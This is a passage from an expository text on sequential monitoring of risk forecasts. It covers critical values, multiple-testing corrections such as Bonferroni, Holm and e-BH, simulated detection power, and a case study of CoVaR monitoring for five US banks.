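To be stricter at some dates than at others, a designer can choose any positive function h(T) and raise an alarm when D_T reaches c·h(T). The simulation then records the maximum of D_T/h(T) in each history, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. Hoga and Demetrescu include such a weight function in their detectors. A bank can use h(T) to divide the probability of a false alarm among its dates, as clinical trials do among their analyses. It has to fix both the function and the detector before the first outcome.

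### Thresholds from large-sample theory

Before computers made simulation fast, researchers usually took critical values from the limiting distribution that a detector approaches as its window grows. Hoga and Demetrescu derive such a limit to compare with their exact method. It involves Brownian motion W, the continuous random path that a long sum of small independent steps approaches. With time measured in window lengths, the standardised sum over a rolling window behaves like the increment W(t + 1) − W(t). Their detector combines several such squared sums, and its maximum approaches the maximum of the corresponding combination of squared increments, with t running from 0 to n/m − 1.

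The limit depends on n and m only through their ratio, and it doesn't depend on p. For a given ratio, the same critical value would therefore serve for a 5% VaR and a 1% VaR, and for windows of 50 and 500 days. This is convenient, but the limit is unreliable for rare events. For a one-sided count of violations over a horizon of four or five window lengths, it puts the critical value roughly three standard deviations above the mean. The table shows the consequences for an intended error of 5%.

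| p | Window | Horizon | Expected violations per window | Alarm at | Actual accumulated error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 250 days | 1,000 days | 12.5 | 23 | about 7% |
| 1% | 50 days | 250 days | 0.5 | 3 | about 13% |

When a window contains half a violation on average, the count is heavily skewed. Three violations are more than three standard deviations above the mean, but much more likely than under a normal distribution. The error also changes sharply between thresholds, falling from about 13% to about 2% when the alarm is raised at four violations instead of three. These results support Hoga and Demetrescu's warning about large-sample approximations.

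### When no known distribution exists

Large-sample theory remains useful where the designer can't reduce the problem to a series with a known distribution, such as when deciding whether a risk model with parameters estimated from past data still fits. Horvath, Lazar and colleagues address this problem for models that produce VaR and ES together in *Sequential Monitoring for Changes in Dynamic Semiparametric Risk Models*. Xue, a co-author, develops a monitor of the same kind in a doctoral thesis, *Essays on Market Risk Measures* (2022).

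Xue's monitor starts from a training sample of M days in which the user trusts the model. A loss function scores the VaR and ES forecasts, and the model's parameters are the values that minimise the average score. At the minimum, the slope of the average score with respect to each parameter is zero. If the parameters still fit, the daily slopes on new data should also average zero, but if the market has changed, their sum will drift away from zero. The detector is the largest of these sums across the parameters, after scaling by their variability in the training sample. After k new days, Xue compares it with the boundary

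c · √M · (1 + k/M) · (k/(M + k))^γ,

where γ, between 0 and ½, controls how the boundary is shaped over time. A γ close to ½ lowers it in the first days of monitoring and raises it later on.

The distribution of the slopes depends on the model and on the behaviour of the returns, so there is no exact null series to simulate. As M grows, however, the maximum of the detector relative to the boundary approaches the largest value of |W(u)|/u^γ for u between 0 and 1 across independent Brownian motions, one for each parameter. Xue simulated this limit a million times. For four parameters, a 5% error and no end date, c is 2.73 with γ = 0 and 3.57 with γ = 0.49. If monitoring stops after as many days as the training sample contains, the value for γ = 0 falls to 1.93, so monitoring without an end date can substantially reduce detection power.

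In samples of realistic size, this monitor raised too many false alarms. To reduce them, Xue updated the estimate of the slopes' variability as new data arrived and multiplied the boundary by 1 + γ/√M. With M = 1,000 days of training data, this raises the boundary by at most about 1.6%, and the increase shrinks to zero as M grows. The theory doesn't determine such corrections, so they have to be judged by simulations from particular models, and the results may not carry over to other markets. Dimitriadis and Hoga similarly criticize the approach of Horvath and colleagues as highly model-specific.

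*Online detection of distributional changes for time series in metric spaces* (Boniece, Horváth and Trapani, 2026) extends large-sample monitoring to almost any data for which one can measure the distance between two observations, including electricity price curves and networks of flights. The method compares recent observations with a training sample and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. Here even the large-sample limit depends on the unknown distribution of the data and on how strongly successive observations are related, so Boniece and colleagues estimate the necessary quantities from the training sample and then simulate the limit. Their theory covers both fixed and open-ended horizons.

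Like other methods that rely on a trusted initial period, these monitors miss a forecaster who has been badly calibrated from the start. For VaR, full distributions and tail forecasts, the exact null distribution is available, so simulation is the better choice. Large-sample methods suit raw forecast errors, point forecasts without a stated probability, and the inputs to a model.

Resampling methods compute the critical value from artificial histories drawn from past data. Because the critical value has to be ready on the first day, these histories must imitate the entire monitoring period before it begins. Hoga and Demetrescu, who discuss resampling for monitors that allow for parameter estimation, note that no resampling method can do this unless the data-generating process is stable or its changes are known exactly in advance.

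### What to fix before the first outcome

The critical value is valid only for the procedure that the designer simulated. Before monitoring begins, the designer therefore has to write down:

- the forecast to be monitored and its probability p;
- the detector, with its weights, its constants and the rule for windows without violations;
- the window length m and the date of the first test;
- the horizon n, counted in outcomes and not in calendar days, so that a market holiday doesn't shift it;
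- the accumulated error α, and whether the alarm is one-sided or two-sided;
- the shape of the critical value over time;
- the number of simulated histories, the random seed and the rounding rule.

Some later changes are harmless. A supervisor may stop monitoring early for any reason, since testing on fewer dates cannot add false alarms. The forecaster may also replace the model halfway through, because the null hypothesis concerns the forecasts, not how the forecaster produced them.

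Extending the horizon, however, increases the accumulated error. Suppose a bank monitors for 500 days with a critical value of 22, sees no alarm, and decides to continue to day 1,000 with the same value. The accumulated error was already 4.9% on day 500, so the extra days take it beyond 5%. If the bank had planned for 1,000 days from the start, it would have needed 24 violations for an alarm throughout, and would have been slower to detect a bad forecaster in the first two years.

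## Monitoring several forecasters or series at once

Suppose a supervisor runs the same monitor on five banks, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. If the banks' losses are independent and all the forecasts are sound, the chance of a false alarm for at least one bank is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten banks it is 65%. A critical value simulated for one series accounts for the error that accumulates over time, but not across series.

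The problem arises when one model forecasts several series, such as the CoVaR of K banks, or when K rival forecasters predict the same outcome, such as next month's inflation.

### Why the designer can't simulate all series together

The chance of at least one false alarm depends on how often false alarms coincide. If five banks hold identical portfolios and each has a detector with a 10% chance of a false alarm, ideal forecasters state the same figure for each bank, all five detectors follow the same path, and the overall chance stays at 10%. If at most one bank has a false alarm in any history, the overall chance is 50%. Finding the true value would require simulating all the series jointly, but the null hypothesis doesn't specify their joint distribution.

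Two banks with ideal 5% value-at-risk forecasts will always have violations on the same days if they hold the same shares, and never if one has bet on a price rise and the other on a fall. A test of the forecasts therefore cannot rely on either pattern. For CoVaR, Dimitriadis and Hoga can simulate the market jointly with any one bank, but not two banks jointly.

The designer could estimate the dependence from past data, but the false-alarm bound would then hold only if the estimate stayed accurate throughout monitoring. Correlations between banks change most in a crisis, when the supervisor most needs the monitor.

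Rival forecasters of the same outcome pose a similar problem because they use different information. In the earlier example, which Strähl and Ziegel also use, one forecaster sees the daily mean μ and the other doesn't. Both are ideal relative to what they know, so each one's 5% figure fails on 5% of days. When one fails, the other also fails about 40% of the time. That share would be only about 15% if the standard deviation of μ were 3 instead of 1. How strongly their failures are related therefore depends on how much information the second forecaster lacks, which the supervisor doesn't know.

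A supervisor who judges all rivals against the same information needs no correction. That information determines a single true quantile, so all ideal rivals forecast the same value, and identical detectors raise false alarms for them on the same day. This standard is demanding, and in the example the forecaster who doesn't see μ fails it. If the supervisor wants to protect everyone who makes good use of limited information from false alarms, a correction is necessary.

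### The bound of Dimitriadis and Hoga

Dimitriadis and Hoga bound the chance of any false alarm without assuming anything about the dependence between banks. Their CoVaR monitor has K + 1 detectors, one for the market's VaR and one for each bank. Let A be the event that the market's detector reaches its critical value v between day m and day n, and let B_k be the event that bank k's detector reaches the critical value c in the same period. If all forecasts are ideal, a false alarm occurs when A or any B_k happens.

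The proof first splits off the detector that all banks share:

P(any false alarm) = P(A) + P(at least one B_k, but not A).

The second term involves several banks at once, so its value is unknown. Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, gives an upper limit:

P(at least one B_k, but not A) ≤ Σ_k P(B_k, but not A).

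Each term in this sum involves only the market and one bank. It equals P(B_k) minus the overlap P(A and B_k), and simulation of a single pair gives both numbers. Hence

P(any false alarm) ≤ P(A) + Σ_k [P(B_k) − P(A and B_k)].

The designer chooses v and c to make the right-hand side as close to α as possible without exceeding it. With one bank, there is no sum across banks, so the inequality becomes an equality and the monitor uses all of α.

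A plain Bonferroni correction leaves out the overlaps, so for five banks and α = 10%, each of the six tests is run at 10%/6, or 1.67%. Suppose instead that all six detectors have the same false-alarm probability ν, and that whenever the market's detector raises a false alarm, a given bank's detector also raises one at some point with probability q. The bound is then ν[1 + K(1 − q)]. For K = 5 and α = 10%, this allows ν = 1.67% if q is 0, 1.82% if q is 10%, and 2.11% if q is 25%.

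At the 5% levels, q is probably small. A market alarm typically means about twice the expected number of violations in a window, but a bank exceeds its CoVaR on only one in twenty of the days with violations. The improvement over plain Bonferroni is therefore probably slight at these levels when there are many banks. It matters more with one or two banks, or when the two series in a pair are more closely linked.

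The reverse CoVaR is the market's VaR given that a particular bank is in distress. Each bank has its own pair of series, so the banks share no detector that could be handled separately. Dimitriadis and Hoga calculate the exact probability that either detector in a pair raises a false alarm and set it to α/K, where K is the number of banks. With five banks and α = 10%, each pair has a 2% false-alarm probability, while plain Bonferroni would run ten tests at 1% each.

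For K separate VaR series, or K rival forecasters, no overlaps are known. The correction is then plain Bonferroni, with α/K for each series.

### One tail probability for all detectors

Many combinations of v and c satisfy the bound. Raising v and lowering c makes the monitor more sensitive to errors in the banks' forecasts and less sensitive to errors in the market's forecast. Dimitriadis and Hoga choose v and c with a four-step algorithm that gives every detector the same probability ν of a false alarm over the whole horizon.

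1. Simulate B histories of the market and one bank, and record the largest value of each detector in each history.
2. For a trial value of ν, let v(ν) be the level that the market's maximum reaches in a share ν of the histories, and let c(ν) be the corresponding level for the bank.
3. Add the share of histories in which the market's maximum reaches v(ν) to K times the share in which only the bank's maximum reaches its level c(ν).
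4. Repeat for a fine grid of values of ν, and choose the one that brings this sum to α or just below.

The result is two critical values, one for the market and one shared by all the banks. The banks can share a value because an ideal forecast gives each of them the same distribution of joint exceedances. The designer simulates only one bank, and K enters only as a multiplier in the third step. A supervisor who adds a sixth bank before monitoring begins can therefore reuse the same simulated histories.

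The multiplier also magnifies simulation error, because any error in c affects every bank. With 10,000 histories and a single series at α = 10%, the accumulated error from simulating the critical value has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. With five banks, the standard deviation of the bound is about 0.65 points, which falls to about 0.2 with 100,000 histories.

The proof works for any division of α, so a supervisor who cares more about some banks than others could divide it unequally, but would have to do so before the first outcome. A common ν has the advantage of making all detectors equally prone to false alarms, as far as the jumps in the detectors allow.

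### False alarms in simulations

Boole's inequality can make a monitor conservative, especially with many series. To measure this, Dimitriadis and Hoga repeated the simulation described earlier with up to ten banks, again using 5,000 histories of 1,000 days and α = 10%. The window was m = 250 days, and the average correlation between any two series was 0.5. The table gives the percentage of histories with a false alarm. The last two columns show which detector raised the first false alarm when both risk levels were 5%.

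| Banks | Any false alarm, 10% levels | Any false alarm, 5% levels | First alarm from the market's detector | First alarm from a given bank's detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.00 | 9.62 | 4.28 | 5.36 |
| 2 | 10.28 | 9.26 | 3.46 | 2.82 to 3.04 |
| 5 | 7.58 | 8.24 | 1.56 | 1.22 to 1.52 |
| 10 | 8.36 | 6.38 | 0.68 | 0.46 to 0.74 |

With ten banks at the 5% levels, the monitor's false alarm probability is about two thirds of the 10% allowed. Splitting the 10% across eleven tests explains little of this gap, since eleven independent tests at 10%/11 each would produce at least one false alarm 9.6% of the time. The rest comes from dependence between the banks, whose false alarms tend to occur in the same histories, and from jumps in the detectors. The detectors jump because joint exceedances are so rare that one more or fewer makes a large difference, and the designer therefore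 has to round the critical value up.

The loss doesn't grow steadily with K. At the 10% levels, the false alarm rate was higher with ten banks than with five. Jumps in the critical values could cause this, but the difference is only 0.8 points and each rate has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so it could also be chance.

The first false alarms were spread evenly. With ten banks at the 5% levels, an equal split would have each of the 11 detectors raise the first false alarm in about 29 of the 5,000 histories, give or take about five by chance, and the actual counts ranged from 23 to 37. The split was less even for the reverse CoVaR, where the banks' VaR detectors raised about twice as many first false alarms as the reverse CoVaR detectors in the same setting. Dimitriadis and Hoga nevertheless describe the results for both measures as relatively balanced.

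The monitors of average losses in a crisis gave similar results. For one bank, between 9.1% and 10.6% of histories contained a false alarm. The lowest false-alarm rate in any simulation was 5.16%, for the marginal expected shortfall of ten banks. That is about half the allowed rate, so the supervisor loses some power in that case in return for a guarantee that holds under any dependence. With more series, a fault can also show up in more places, which partly offsets the stricter critical values.

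### Attributing an alarm to one series

Every detector has its own critical value, so an alarm identifies the series that caused it. Dimitriadis and Hoga consider this a main advantage of their correction.

They illustrate attribution with forecasts for five large US banks during the global financial crisis. The forecasts come from a model that assumes constant correlations and normally distributed shocks. The first failure they identify is in the forecasts for Wells Fargo, both for the effect of market distress on the bank and for the effect of the bank's distress on the market. They suggest that the bank's heavy reliance on mortgage lending explains this. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the result, and one episode can't show how often the first alarm points to the most exposed bank.

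An alarm shows that a bank's forecasts failed, which can happen at a well-run bank if the model understates its risk. A fragile bank with accurate forecasts should not trigger one. The first bank to trigger an alarm may not have the worst forecasts, because joint exceedances are so few that one more can change the order of the alarms. The supervisor can keep monitoring the other banks after the first alarm without raising the bound on the false-alarm probability, because the bound already covers false alarms in any series up to day n.

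An alarm can be reliably attributed to a bank only if the market's VaR is sound. Suppose the market's VaR is too low, so that market losses exceed it on 10% of days instead of 5%, while the bank's figure is correct for those days. Joint exceedances then occur on 0.5% of days instead of 0.25%, and the bank's detector may raise an alarm because of the error in the market's forecast. The supervisor should therefore check the market's detector before blaming a bank. If the market's detector is close to its own critical value, the bank's alarm is ambiguous.

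Rival forecasters of one outcome share no such component, so each alarm applies to one forecaster.

### Holm's step-down rule

*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) gives a rule that has the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and is never less powerful. The rule orders the K tests by p-value, which is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It compares the smallest p-value with α/K. If it rejects that hypothesis, it compares the next smallest with α/(K − 1), then α/(K − 2), and so on, and it stops at the first hypothesis it does not reject. For five tests at α = 10%, the limits are 2%, 2.5%, 3.3%, 5% and 10%.

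To prove this, suppose that j of the hypotheses are true. By Boole's inequality, all j of their p-values are above α/j with probability at least 1 − α. Before the rule reaches a true hypothesis, it can reject at most the K − j false ones, so the limit at that point is at most α/j. If all j p-values are above α/j, the rule therefore stops without rejecting any true hypothesis.

Holm's example has ten tests, each of whether a normal mean is zero. Four means are zero, four are far from zero and two are moderately far. The probability of rejecting both moderate cases is 0.439 with Bonferroni and 0.565 with Holm's rule. Holm concluded that his rule should replace Bonferroni wherever people use Bonferroni.

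Dimitriadis and Hoga keep their Bonferroni-type correction instead of using a step-down rule. They cite Holm, who wrote that the gain from switching is small if all the hypotheses are "almost true" and can be considerable if some are "completely wrong". In their view, systemic risk builds up slowly at all banks, so at first all the hypotheses are almost true and a step-down rule would add little.

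A simpler argument leads to the same conclusion. Holm's first limit is α/K, the same as Bonferroni's, so the first alarm comes on the same day under both rules, and a supervisor who intends to act on it gains nothing from stepping down. Neither argument shows that Bonferroni is close to the best possible monitor, because both only compare it with Holm's rule, which also has to allow for every possible dependence. The evidence that little is lost comes from the simulations, which cover at most ten banks.

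If the supervisor wants to know about every failed forecaster, the step-down rule helps after the first alarm. Bartroff and Song (2013), in *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses*, adapt it to data that arrive over time. Their version needs only a valid sequential test for each stream, and its guarantee holds under any dependence between streams, even if two are identical. In one of their examples, three streams have statistics of 2.03, 2.03 and 1.22 after seven observations. The limits are 1.93 for the first rejection, 1.53 for the second and 0.86 for the third, so the procedure rejects all three hypotheses at once, although the third statistic is below the first limit.

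The same idea works for a monitor with a fixed horizon. Suppose a supervisor counts violations of two banks' 5% VaR in 250-day windows over 1,000 days and allows a total error of 10%. Each bank starts with 5%, which requires 24 violations for an alarm. Once one bank triggers an alarm, the other can use the full 10%, which lowers its critical value to 23. The supervisor can apply this lower value to the second bank's largest count so far, so if that bank had 23 violations in an earlier window, its alarm comes on the same day as the first. Because the largest count never falls, Holm's rule would also give every one of these alarms at the end of the period.

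For CoVaR, stepping down after a market alarm makes less sense, since that alarm already puts the banks' results in doubt.

### Controlling the share of false alarms

With hundreds of series, guarding against even one false alarm makes bad forecasts harder to detect. For a retailer that monitors sales forecasts for 1,115 stores, as in the Rossmann data, a Bonferroni correction at 10% allows each store only a 0.009% chance of a false alarm. The retailer may not mind a few false alarms if most alarms are real. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, counted as zero when there are no alarms. If every forecast is sound, every alarm is false, so the FDR equals the probability of any alarm. Controlling the FDR is therefore more lenient than controlling the probability of any false alarm only when some forecasts are bad.

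The usual way to control the FDR over time is with e-processes, which are nonnegative running measures of evidence. If the forecasts are calibrated, the expected value of an e-process is at most one whenever the user stops. For one series, raising an alarm when the e-process reaches 1/α keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α. With K series, the e-BH procedure finds the largest r for which at least r series have reached K/(αr), and raises alarms for the r series with the most evidence. For five series and α = 10%, one alarm requires a value of 50, two require 25 each, and five require 10 each. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) uses these thresholds to detect changes in many streams. If no stream has changed, the probability that this procedure ever raises an alarm is at most α.

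The guarantee depends on what information is used to decide when to stop. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, show that an e-process that is valid for one series alone may not be valid when the decision to stop depends on other series. Suppose one forecaster of inflation is ideal given past inflation alone, while a rival also uses energy prices, which help predict next month's figure. Someone who watches both can stop just before a month that is likely to reduce the evidence against the first forecaster. The expected value of the first forecaster's e-process at the stopping time can then exceed one, so the e-process is no longer valid.

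The problem does not arise if the series are independent, or if each e-process is valid given everything known about all the series. A null hypothesis like that of Dimitriadis and Hoga meets the second condition, because their ideal forecast is correct given all past data on the market and every bank. If rival forecasters are ideal only relative to their own information, the user has to check whether the second condition holds.

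Another drawback is that e-BH can withdraw an alarm. With two series and α = 10%, a single alarm requires an e-value of at least 20, and two alarms require at least 10 each. If both series are at 12, both receive alarms. If the second falls to 9 the next day, both alarms are withdrawn, even though the first series is still at 12. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025) argue in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* that collecting more data should never make a user lose a discovery, and that procedures should therefore use the highest value each process has reached.

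However, e-BH loses its FDR guarantee when applied to those maxima. Tavyrikov and colleagues construct two dependent e-processes for which the FDR is about 1.08α, slightly above the bound of α. To fix this, they first shrink each maximum M, for instance to √M − 1, which turns 121 into 10. In their simulation with 200 hypotheses, this correction reduced power appreciably. The FDR stayed below α even without it, so the failure may be rare in practice.

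### Averaging the evidence

E-values, the values of such processes at a given moment, are also easy to combine across series. If every forecast is sound, each e-value has an expected value of at most one, and so does the average of K e-values, even if they are dependent. An alarm when the average reaches 1/α therefore needs no further correction. Valentin recommends averaging for checking one model at several coverage levels, and *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) proposes it for monitoring many chess players at once.

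Averaging the e-values detects that something is wrong at least as quickly as applying a Bonferroni correction to them. With five series and α = 10%, the Bonferroni correction raises an alarm only when one series' e-value reaches 50. The average is then at least 10, which is its own alarm threshold, and it may have reached 10 earlier if several series had moderate evidence.

An average above 10 doesn't show which series is at fault. To identify one, the supervisor can require that the average over every group containing that series reaches 10. A false alarm for any sound series would require the average over all sound series to reach 10, which has a probability of at most 10%. With two series at 15 and 8, the first receives an alarm because its own value is 15 and the average of the two is 11.5. Both Bonferroni and e-BH would have required it to reach 20.

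The averages have to combine values from the same date. Tavyrikov and colleagues show that averaging each series' highest value so far doesn't keep the error within α. A version of this problem also arises with a single forecaster. When a model issues 12-month inflation forecasts every month, successive forecasts overlap, so Grob and colleagues split the evidence into twelve interleaved sequences. Each sequence is valid relative to its own delayed information, but their average need not be valid at every stopping time. One solution is to average the twelve running maxima and multiply the threshold by e·log(12), where e is Euler's number. For α = 10%, this raises the threshold from 10 to about 68.

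### Comparing forecasters with each other

With many rival forecasters, one can also monitor whether they remain equally accurate, instead of whether each is calibrated. Golosnoy and Okhrin, in *Nonparametric monitoring of equal predictive ability*, score each forecaster's errors each period and compute two statistics across the K scores. The first counts how many scores are unusually far from the common average, and the second measures whether scores above the average tend to be further from it than scores below. They smooth both over time and raise an alarm when either crosses its limit. The second statistic is good at detecting when one forecaster becomes more or less accurate than the rest. The first can also detect when one improves as much as another gets worse.

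This approach becomes more powerful as K grows, and its limits are accurate with about 20 or more forecasters. It therefore suits large panels, such as surveys of economists, for which a Bonferroni correction would be strict. But Golosnoy and Okhrin set the average run length to between 20 and 100 periods instead of bounding the accumulated error, so false alarms are frequent.

They also assume that the forecasters' scores are uncorrelated. Forecasters who predict the same outcome usually err together, for example when inflation jumps unexpectedly, so the user first has to estimate and remove the correlation. The Bonferroni approach doesn't require modeling this dependence. An alarm means only that the forecasters are no longer equally good. If 20 economists all understate the risk of high inflation to the same degree, their scores stay equal and this monitor won't detect the problem, while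 a calibration monitor would eventually reject all 20.

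## How reliably and how quickly bad forecasts are caught

The critical value limits how often a monitor raises an alarm when forecasts are ideal. Whether and how soon it catches bad forecasts depends on what is wrong with them, so researchers have to simulate a particular fault or run the monitor on a historical episode in which forecasts went wrong.

### A forecaster who misses a change in volatility

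Dimitriadis and Hoga simulate daily losses for a market and K banks with a GARCH model, the standard model of changing volatility. In each series, the variance of tomorrow's loss is

0.1 + 0.1 × (today's loss)² + b × (today's variance).

The coefficient b, the persistence, controls how slowly the effect of a large loss fades. On a chosen day, b jumps from 0.7 to 0.85 in every series, and so does a second persistence parameter, for the correlations between the series. The forecaster knows the model and its old parameters exactly but doesn't update them after the jump. As in the simulations of false alarms, the horizon is 1,000 days, the window 250 days and the allowed error 10%.

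Because the average squared loss equals the average variance V, the formula gives V = 0.1 + 0.1V + bV, so V = 0.1/(0.9 − b). The jump in b raises the average variance from 0.5 to 2. Larger losses still raise the forecast, because it depends on the squared loss, but their effect fades too quickly. With the old persistence, the average forecast variance F satisfies F = 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.7F, so it rises only to 1, half the true value.

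If the persistence changes to b, the same calculation gives a true variance of 0.3/(1 − b) times the forecast variance. The next table shows the resulting violation rates for a 5% value-at-risk (VaR) forecast under the simulation's heavy-tailed t-distribution. The last column uses the simple counting rule from the section on critical values, which raises an alarm at 24 violations in 250 days and has an accumulated error of 3.7% over 1,000 days. The figures are approximate because the ratio of the two variances changes from day to day.

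| Persistence after the break | True variance / forecast variance | Violation rate | Chance that a full window after the break has 24 or more violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 (no break) | 1.0 | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 6.3% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 1.5 | 8.0% | 21% |
| 0.85 | 2.0 | 10.7% | 74% |

A forecaster who understates the variance by a sixth, as in the second row, is very unlikely to trigger an alarm, while one who understates it by half will probably trigger one. Dimitriadis and Hoga also vary the size of the break and find, as expected, more power against larger breaks. Chu and colleagues had already found in 1996 that the speed of detection depends on the size of the change relative to the noise in the data. The baseline jump to 0.85 is a large fault, so high power against it is little evidence of power against milder ones.

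### Faults that begin late

Power also falls when the break comes later in the horizon, because a rolling window fills with bad days only gradually. Under the same counting rule, if the violation rate jumps from 5% to 10.7%, the window's count changes as follows.

| Trading days since the break | Expected violations in the window | Chance that the count is 24 or more on that day |
| --- | --- | --- |
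| 50 | 15.3 | 2% |
| 100 | 18.2 | 10% |
| 150 | 21.0 | 28% |
| 200 | 23.9 | 52% |
| 250 | 26.7 | 74% |

The chance of an alarm on or before each day is somewhat higher, because the count may have reached 24 on an earlier day. But volatility in the simulated model takes about two weeks to make half of its rise, which delays the violations a little. Either way, a monitor with a 250-day window typically needs most of a year to catch a forecaster whose figures fail twice as often as promised. If the break comes on day 900, the monitoring period will probably end without an alarm.

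A break in the first days can't cause an alarm before day 250, but by then the window contains almost only bad data, so an alarm is likely as soon as monitoring starts. Dimitriadis and Hoga measure power as the share of histories with an alarm by day 1,000, and by that measure an early break is the easiest to detect, despite the long wait. A supervisor also needs to know the distribution of the delay.

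CUSUM methods do not solve the problem of detecting faults that start late, since Olmo and Pouliot showed in 2008 that these methods lack the power to detect VaR failures soon after the failures begin.

### Why the market's detector usually fires first

With ideal forecasts, the market's VaR detector and each bank's CoVaR detector raise the first alarm about equally often. After the break, the market's detector usually raises it first. Dimitriadis and Hoga think this is most likely because VaR is less far out in the tail than CoVaR.

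With both levels at 5%, ideal forecasts produce joint exceedances on 0.25% of days. After the simulated break, joint exceedances occur on just under 1% of days, nearly four times the ideal rate, while the rate of market violations only doubles. The CoVaR forecasts are therefore further off in relative terms.

However, joint exceedances are so rare that even a fourfold increase can be missed by chance. To keep the probability of a false alarm over 1,000 days below 5%, a rule that counts only joint exceedances must require four within 250 days. A full window after the break contains 2.4 on average and at least four only about one time in five. The market's count reaches its own critical value about three times in four.

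The design also favours the market's detector. Persistence rises in every series at once, so the market's VaR is as wrong as any bank's, and the average correlation between the series stays near 0.5. A fault in only the link between one bank and the market would leave the market's violations unchanged, so only the bank's detector could find it. The simulated power therefore comes largely from the easier part of the task and may overstate how well the monitor detects errors in systemic risk alone.

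Dimitriadis and Hoga repeated the simulation with 1, 2, 5 and 10 banks, and they argue that monitoring several series makes detection more likely and faster. But the detectors share the 10% allowed error, so the market's detector can use about 5 percentage points with one bank and only about 1 with ten. When the market's own forecast is the clearest sign of trouble, adding banks makes it harder for that forecast to trigger an alarm. Adding banks should help more when faults affect a few institutions that nobody can identify in advance.

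The detectors for conditional and marginal expected shortfall, which are average losses in a crisis, also had good power against this break. They raised the first alarm considerably less often than the CoVaR detectors, though a detector that is not first may still raise an alarm later. Dimitriadis and Hoga suspect that the more complicated construction of the expected shortfall detectors explains the difference.

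In these simulations the forecaster knows the old parameters exactly. Real forecasters have to estimate them, and Dimitriadis and Hoga also simulated forecasts from models estimated on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 days of earlier data. The monitor raised an alarm more often when the estimation period was shorter, whether or not a break occurred. Without a break, the alarm rate reached 20%, twice the allowed level. Some of the higher power after short estimation periods is therefore due to estimation error, so an alarm does not by itself show that the monitor detected the break.

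### Whether an alarm leads to better forecasts

Re-estimating the model after an alarm should improve the forecasts for the rest of the period, and an ordinary backtest at the end should then show fewer problems. Hoga and Demetrescu checked this with Christoffersen's 1998 backtest in their comparison of window lengths, and the monitored forecasts did better.

This is a more useful measure than power alone, because an alarm that comes too late to improve any forecasts does not count in the monitor's favor. But it depends on the repair as well as the monitor. A prompt alarm will look worthless if re-estimation does not fix the model, either because the model has the wrong structure or because there are too few new data, while even a mediocre detector will look good if the model is easy to repair.

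Hoga and Demetrescu also applied their monitors to major stock indices during the COVID-19 pandemic and conclude that the study illustrates the economic benefits of monitoring. The episode suits a monitor well because volatility rose within weeks to levels that models estimated on calmer years did not predict. But it is a single episode, and the indices fell together in February and March 2020, so studying several provides little more independent evidence than studying one.

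### Five US banks in four periods

Dimitriadis and Hoga tested their CoVaR monitor on the S&P 500 Financials index, which stands for the market, and on Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. They chose four periods of 1,000 trading days each:

- the global financial crisis (September 2005 to September 2009);
- a calm period (January 2013 to December 2016);
- the COVID-19 pandemic (March 2017 to March 2021);
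- the tariffs of President Trump (October 2021 to October 2025).

The window was again 250 days, both risk levels were 5%, and the allowed error was 10% per period.

The forecasts came from two models, which Dimitriadis and Hoga estimated on the 1,500 trading days before each period. Both models let each series' volatility change from day to day. The simpler one, which they deliberately chose as an inferior model, assumes that correlations never change and that shocks are normally distributed. The dynamic one lets correlations vary, uses a heavy-tailed t-distribution, and has done relatively well in earlier comparisons of such models.

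| Period | Simple model | Dynamic model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial crisis | Alarm from a CoVaR detector | No alarm |
| Calm period | No alarm | No alarm |
| COVID-19 | Alarm from a CoVaR detector | Alarm from the VaR detector |
| Tariffs | Alarm from a CoVaR detector | No alarm |

The alarm that singled out Wells Fargo came during the financial crisis. Monitoring the reverse CoVaR gave similar results. The simple model again passed in the calm period and failed in the others. Its alarms came mainly from the reverse CoVaR detectors, while the dynamic model's came mostly from the VaR detectors.

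If the simple model's forecasts had been ideal and the four periods independent, the chance of an alarm in at least three of them would have been about 0.4%, so the alarms are strong evidence against the model. Unlike most of the alarms in the simulation, they came from the CoVaR detectors. A supervisor who monitored only the market's VaR would have missed them, which Dimitriadis and Hoga regard as a reason to monitor systemic risk directly.

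They attribute the failure to the model's constant correlations, but the two models also differ in their distribution of shocks, and this difference alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose that the forecaster has every variance and correlation right but assumes normal shocks, while the true shocks follow the simulation's t-distribution with a correlation of 0.5. The 5% VaR forecast for the market is then slightly too high, and the market's losses exceed it on only 4.4% of days. But the normal distribution greatly underestimates how often two series have extreme losses on the same day, so joint exceedances occur on about 0.55% of days, more than twice the forecast rate. The CoVaR detectors would therefore tend to raise alarms when the VaR detector did not, even with constant correlations in the market. Separating the two explanations would require testing a model with constant correlations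 and heavy tails.

The evidence on the dynamic model is less clear. *Systemic Risk Surveillance* states in its introduction that the monitor cannot reject the model's forecasts, but the VaR detector did raise an alarm after the start of the pandemic. That alarm is weak evidence against the model, because with a 10% false-alarm rate in each of four independent periods, even an ideal forecaster has up to a 34% chance of at least one. If estimation error doubles the rate to 20%, as in the worst simulated case, the chance is 59%. The lack of alarms in the other periods doesn't show that the CoVaR forecasts were sound either, because joint exceedances are so rare at the 5% levels that the monitor can easily miss a moderate error.

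In the calm period, even the model chosen to be inferior passed. Dimitriadis and Hoga note that this agrees with earlier comparisons, in which models with constant correlations did as well in quiet markets as models with changing ones. Low power could also partly explain the result, since a real fault in the joint tail may produce no more than one or two extra events in four years.

### How the periods were placed

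The dates of the crisis periods made detection easier. Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, and the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on 13 March 2020. Each event fell on about day 750 of its period, long after the monitor had filled its first window, and left 250 days to raise an alarm. After the tariff announcement of 2 April 2025, about 140 days remained. That period also includes another shock to the banks, the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023.

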